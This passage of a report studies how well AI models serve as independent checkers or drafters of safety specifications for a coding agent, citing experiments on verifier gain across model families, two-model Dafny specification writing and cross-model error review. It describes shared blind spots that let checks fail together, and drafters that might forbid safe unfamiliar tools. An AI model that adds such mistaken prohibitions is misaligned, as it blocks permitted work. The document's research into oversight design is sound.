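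On this exam, the second model didn't need to be much stronger, since how well the measure worked was unrelated to the accuracy gap between the two models. On trivia questions, a stronger second model helped more, and in some pairs the answering model's own uncertainty was a better guide than the measure.

Neither measure can detect a mistake that both models make. If both drafts permit emptying a file, they don't disagree, so nobody asks a person about it. The Gradient Institute therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement about an unusual or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign. A company could have a person review a sample of the unusual actions that every draft allows.

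### Checking within and across families

No experiment has combined formal safety specifications from several models and measured the gaps that remained. The largest related experiment, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), concerns checking answers. In it, 37 open models answered nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to science exams, and judged whether their own and other models' answers were right.

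Lu and colleagues asked how much a checker would help if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. They define the verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, so the gain is about 22 percentage points.

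Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families. Lu and colleagues also used embeddings to compare the models' written solutions. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families.

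Part of the gap between families may arise because a checker adds more to a weaker model. The checker in the example would add 22 points to a model that is right 60% of the time but only 6 points to one that is right 90% of the time. A strong checker's relatives tend to be strong too, while models in other families may be weaker, so the checker could produce larger gains across families even if it judged answers from every family equally well. The results on accepted wrong answers are better evidence of shared blind spots, although stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

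Another disadvantage of self-checking is that some newer models had little to gain from it, because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. A drafter that has already reconsidered its draft may similarly add little if the company asks it to look again.

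Checking helped most with mathematics and logic, where an answer can be easier to check than to find. It helped less with questions of fact, because the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. Noticing that a specification omits overwriting is more like answering a question of fact, since a second model will notice the omission only if it knows that overwriting destroys the old contents.

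### Two models writing specifications

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) used two models on a task much closer to drafting. The models received 110 ordinary programs in the language Dafny, with English comments and some tests. For each program, a model had to write the formal specification and whatever else the verifier needed to prove that the program met it. If the proof failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.

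Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 96.4% of the programs within ten attempts. When Claude and GPT-5.2 both worked on each attempt and the system kept the better result, they succeeded on 98.2%, or two more programs. Each attempt by the pair cost 7.9 cents instead of 4.4 and took nearly twice as long. With equal numbers of outputs, however, the second model brought no visible advantage. The pair produced ten outputs in its first five attempts, as many as Claude alone produced in ten, and by then it had succeeded on 94.5% of the programs.

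The experiment also used one model's specification for each program instead of combining several. The system preferred specifications that passed the verifier, and then the shortest. Choosing a safety specification this way would be risky, because a short draft that verifies easily may leave things out.

Human-written tests were better at revealing gaps. In Faria and colleagues' system, Dafny checks each test using only the specification, not the program. One program searches a list for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. Claude once wrote a specification that also allowed results such as −5. The program never returns −5 and still satisfied this looser specification, but the tests failed, which exposed the gap. In another attempt, Claude required the program to return the first matching position, although the English description allowed any matching position. Tests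 that are supposed to fail can catch this kind of error. If Dafny can prove that the result must be the first position, the specification is too strict.

Faria and colleagues found that 106 of the 110 final specifications were logically equivalent to experts' versions. The other four fitted the program but not the English description, and Claude corrected all four after tests of this second kind. These were small programs with known requirements, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the method would work for open-ended safety rules, but a company could still use the method there. Besides checking a combined specification against known accidents, it could test the specification on ordinary jobs that must be allowed, such as clearing temporary files inside the project folder, to find mistaken prohibitions.

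### A second reviewer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested what a different model adds to a review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. Fresh sessions of Claude and three models from other developers then looked for the errors.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. As Song acknowledges, the experiment doesn't show whether this gain came from using a different model or a more capable one. A single review by GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces for which a comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

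The coincident-failure ratio suggests that GPT-5.4 was a better partner in this comparison because it missed fewer errors, not because its misses coincided less with Claude's. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, they would have shared about 54. They shared 65, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio for the two Claude reviews is about the same or slightly lower.

Another of Song's measures gives more support for using different models. Two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their discoveries, while reviews by Claude and another model shared 37–46%. Song notes that differences in how many errors each model finds could also produce this pattern. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, so coming from a different developer did not make up for its lower ability.

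Some of the underlying records are uncertain. Song excluded one set of Claude's self-reviews because most of its text appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The records of Claude's other reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. A program decided whether a reviewer had found a planted error, partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions. In the first round, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score.

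By an automatic count, 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly reported that an unfamiliar feature or tool didn't exist. A drafter with different training might likewise forbid a safe new tool because the tool is unfamiliar.

### Separate organisations, same model

Engineers had rules about independence long before they used language models. IEEE 1012 is a standard for verification and validation, most recently revised by the engineering association IEEE (2025). Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the need it was built for. If the specification omits overwriting, a system can pass verification and still fail validation.

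The standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written for a review of NASA's Space Shuttle software, explains what each requires:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools.
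- Managerial independence means that an outside organisation decides what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to pursue.
- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so they can't stop an inconvenient investigation by cutting its funds.

The US Navy achieved all three for its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory develop the software and another check it. A company with a coding agent could similarly hire an outside firm to draft the agent's specification.

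Ghanem points out that two organisations could meet all three requirements and still license the same model, or fine-tune their models from the same base. Their staff, managers and budgets would be separate, but both might use a model that treats emptying a file as harmless. The organisations' independence would help them resist pressure to approve a product, but it would be weak evidence that their models don't fail together.

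The National Academies accept that checkers sometimes have to share a compiler or simulator with the developers, but recommend extra tests to make sure the shared tool doesn't hide errors. A shared drafting model is arguably the same kind of tool. An outside firm could therefore ask which models the developer used, choose a different one if possible, and otherwise test its drafter on harms the agent is known to cause. The developer's answer may be incomplete, since models can be derived from others that were not disclosed.

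Separation also has a drawback. The US Air Force found that the further a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. A team inside the company learns the system faster but is more vulnerable to errors of omission, because it shares the developers' environment and culture.

### Rules that don't come from a model

If models from different developers still share many assumptions, a company may gain more by adding a different method than by adding another model. The Gradient Institute recommends using human review and rule-based checks alongside models with different training. Each method can find gaps that the others miss.

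| Source of constraints | What it can add | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | Knowledge of what people value, such as the only copy of a photograph | Unfamiliar technical routes to harm, and cases that people also forget |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | A systematic list of the operations by which a program can change a file | Which changes matter, and effects outside the code it examines |
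| Tests from real incidents | Harms that actually happened, including ones no drafter expected | Harms that have not happened yet or that nobody reported |
| Another language model | Many suggestions at low cost, including unusual combinations | Whatever its training has in common with the other drafters' |

Static analysis would be especially useful against the gap in the coding agent's specification. A program changes files through a limited set of requests to the operating system, one of which can empty a file while opening it. An analysis tool that works from the full list would report that request as a way to change the file's contents, whether or not anyone thinks of it as deletion. The tool couldn't determine that losing photographs matters, but a person could say so in one sentence, without having to think of every way the agent might lose them.

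Human drafters aren't necessarily independent either. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made many of the same mistakes without any AI, and people who write with a language model may adopt its assumptions. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A company that wants a human draft as a separate source should therefore have the writer list the main dangers before seeing any model's version.

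Incident records avoid this problem because they start from what happened rather than from anyone's expectations. They have their own bias, since people record only the losses they notice. If an agent quietly damages a file, the damage may not appear in the records for years. Models have probably read many of the best-known public accident reports, so these may add less than the company's own records.
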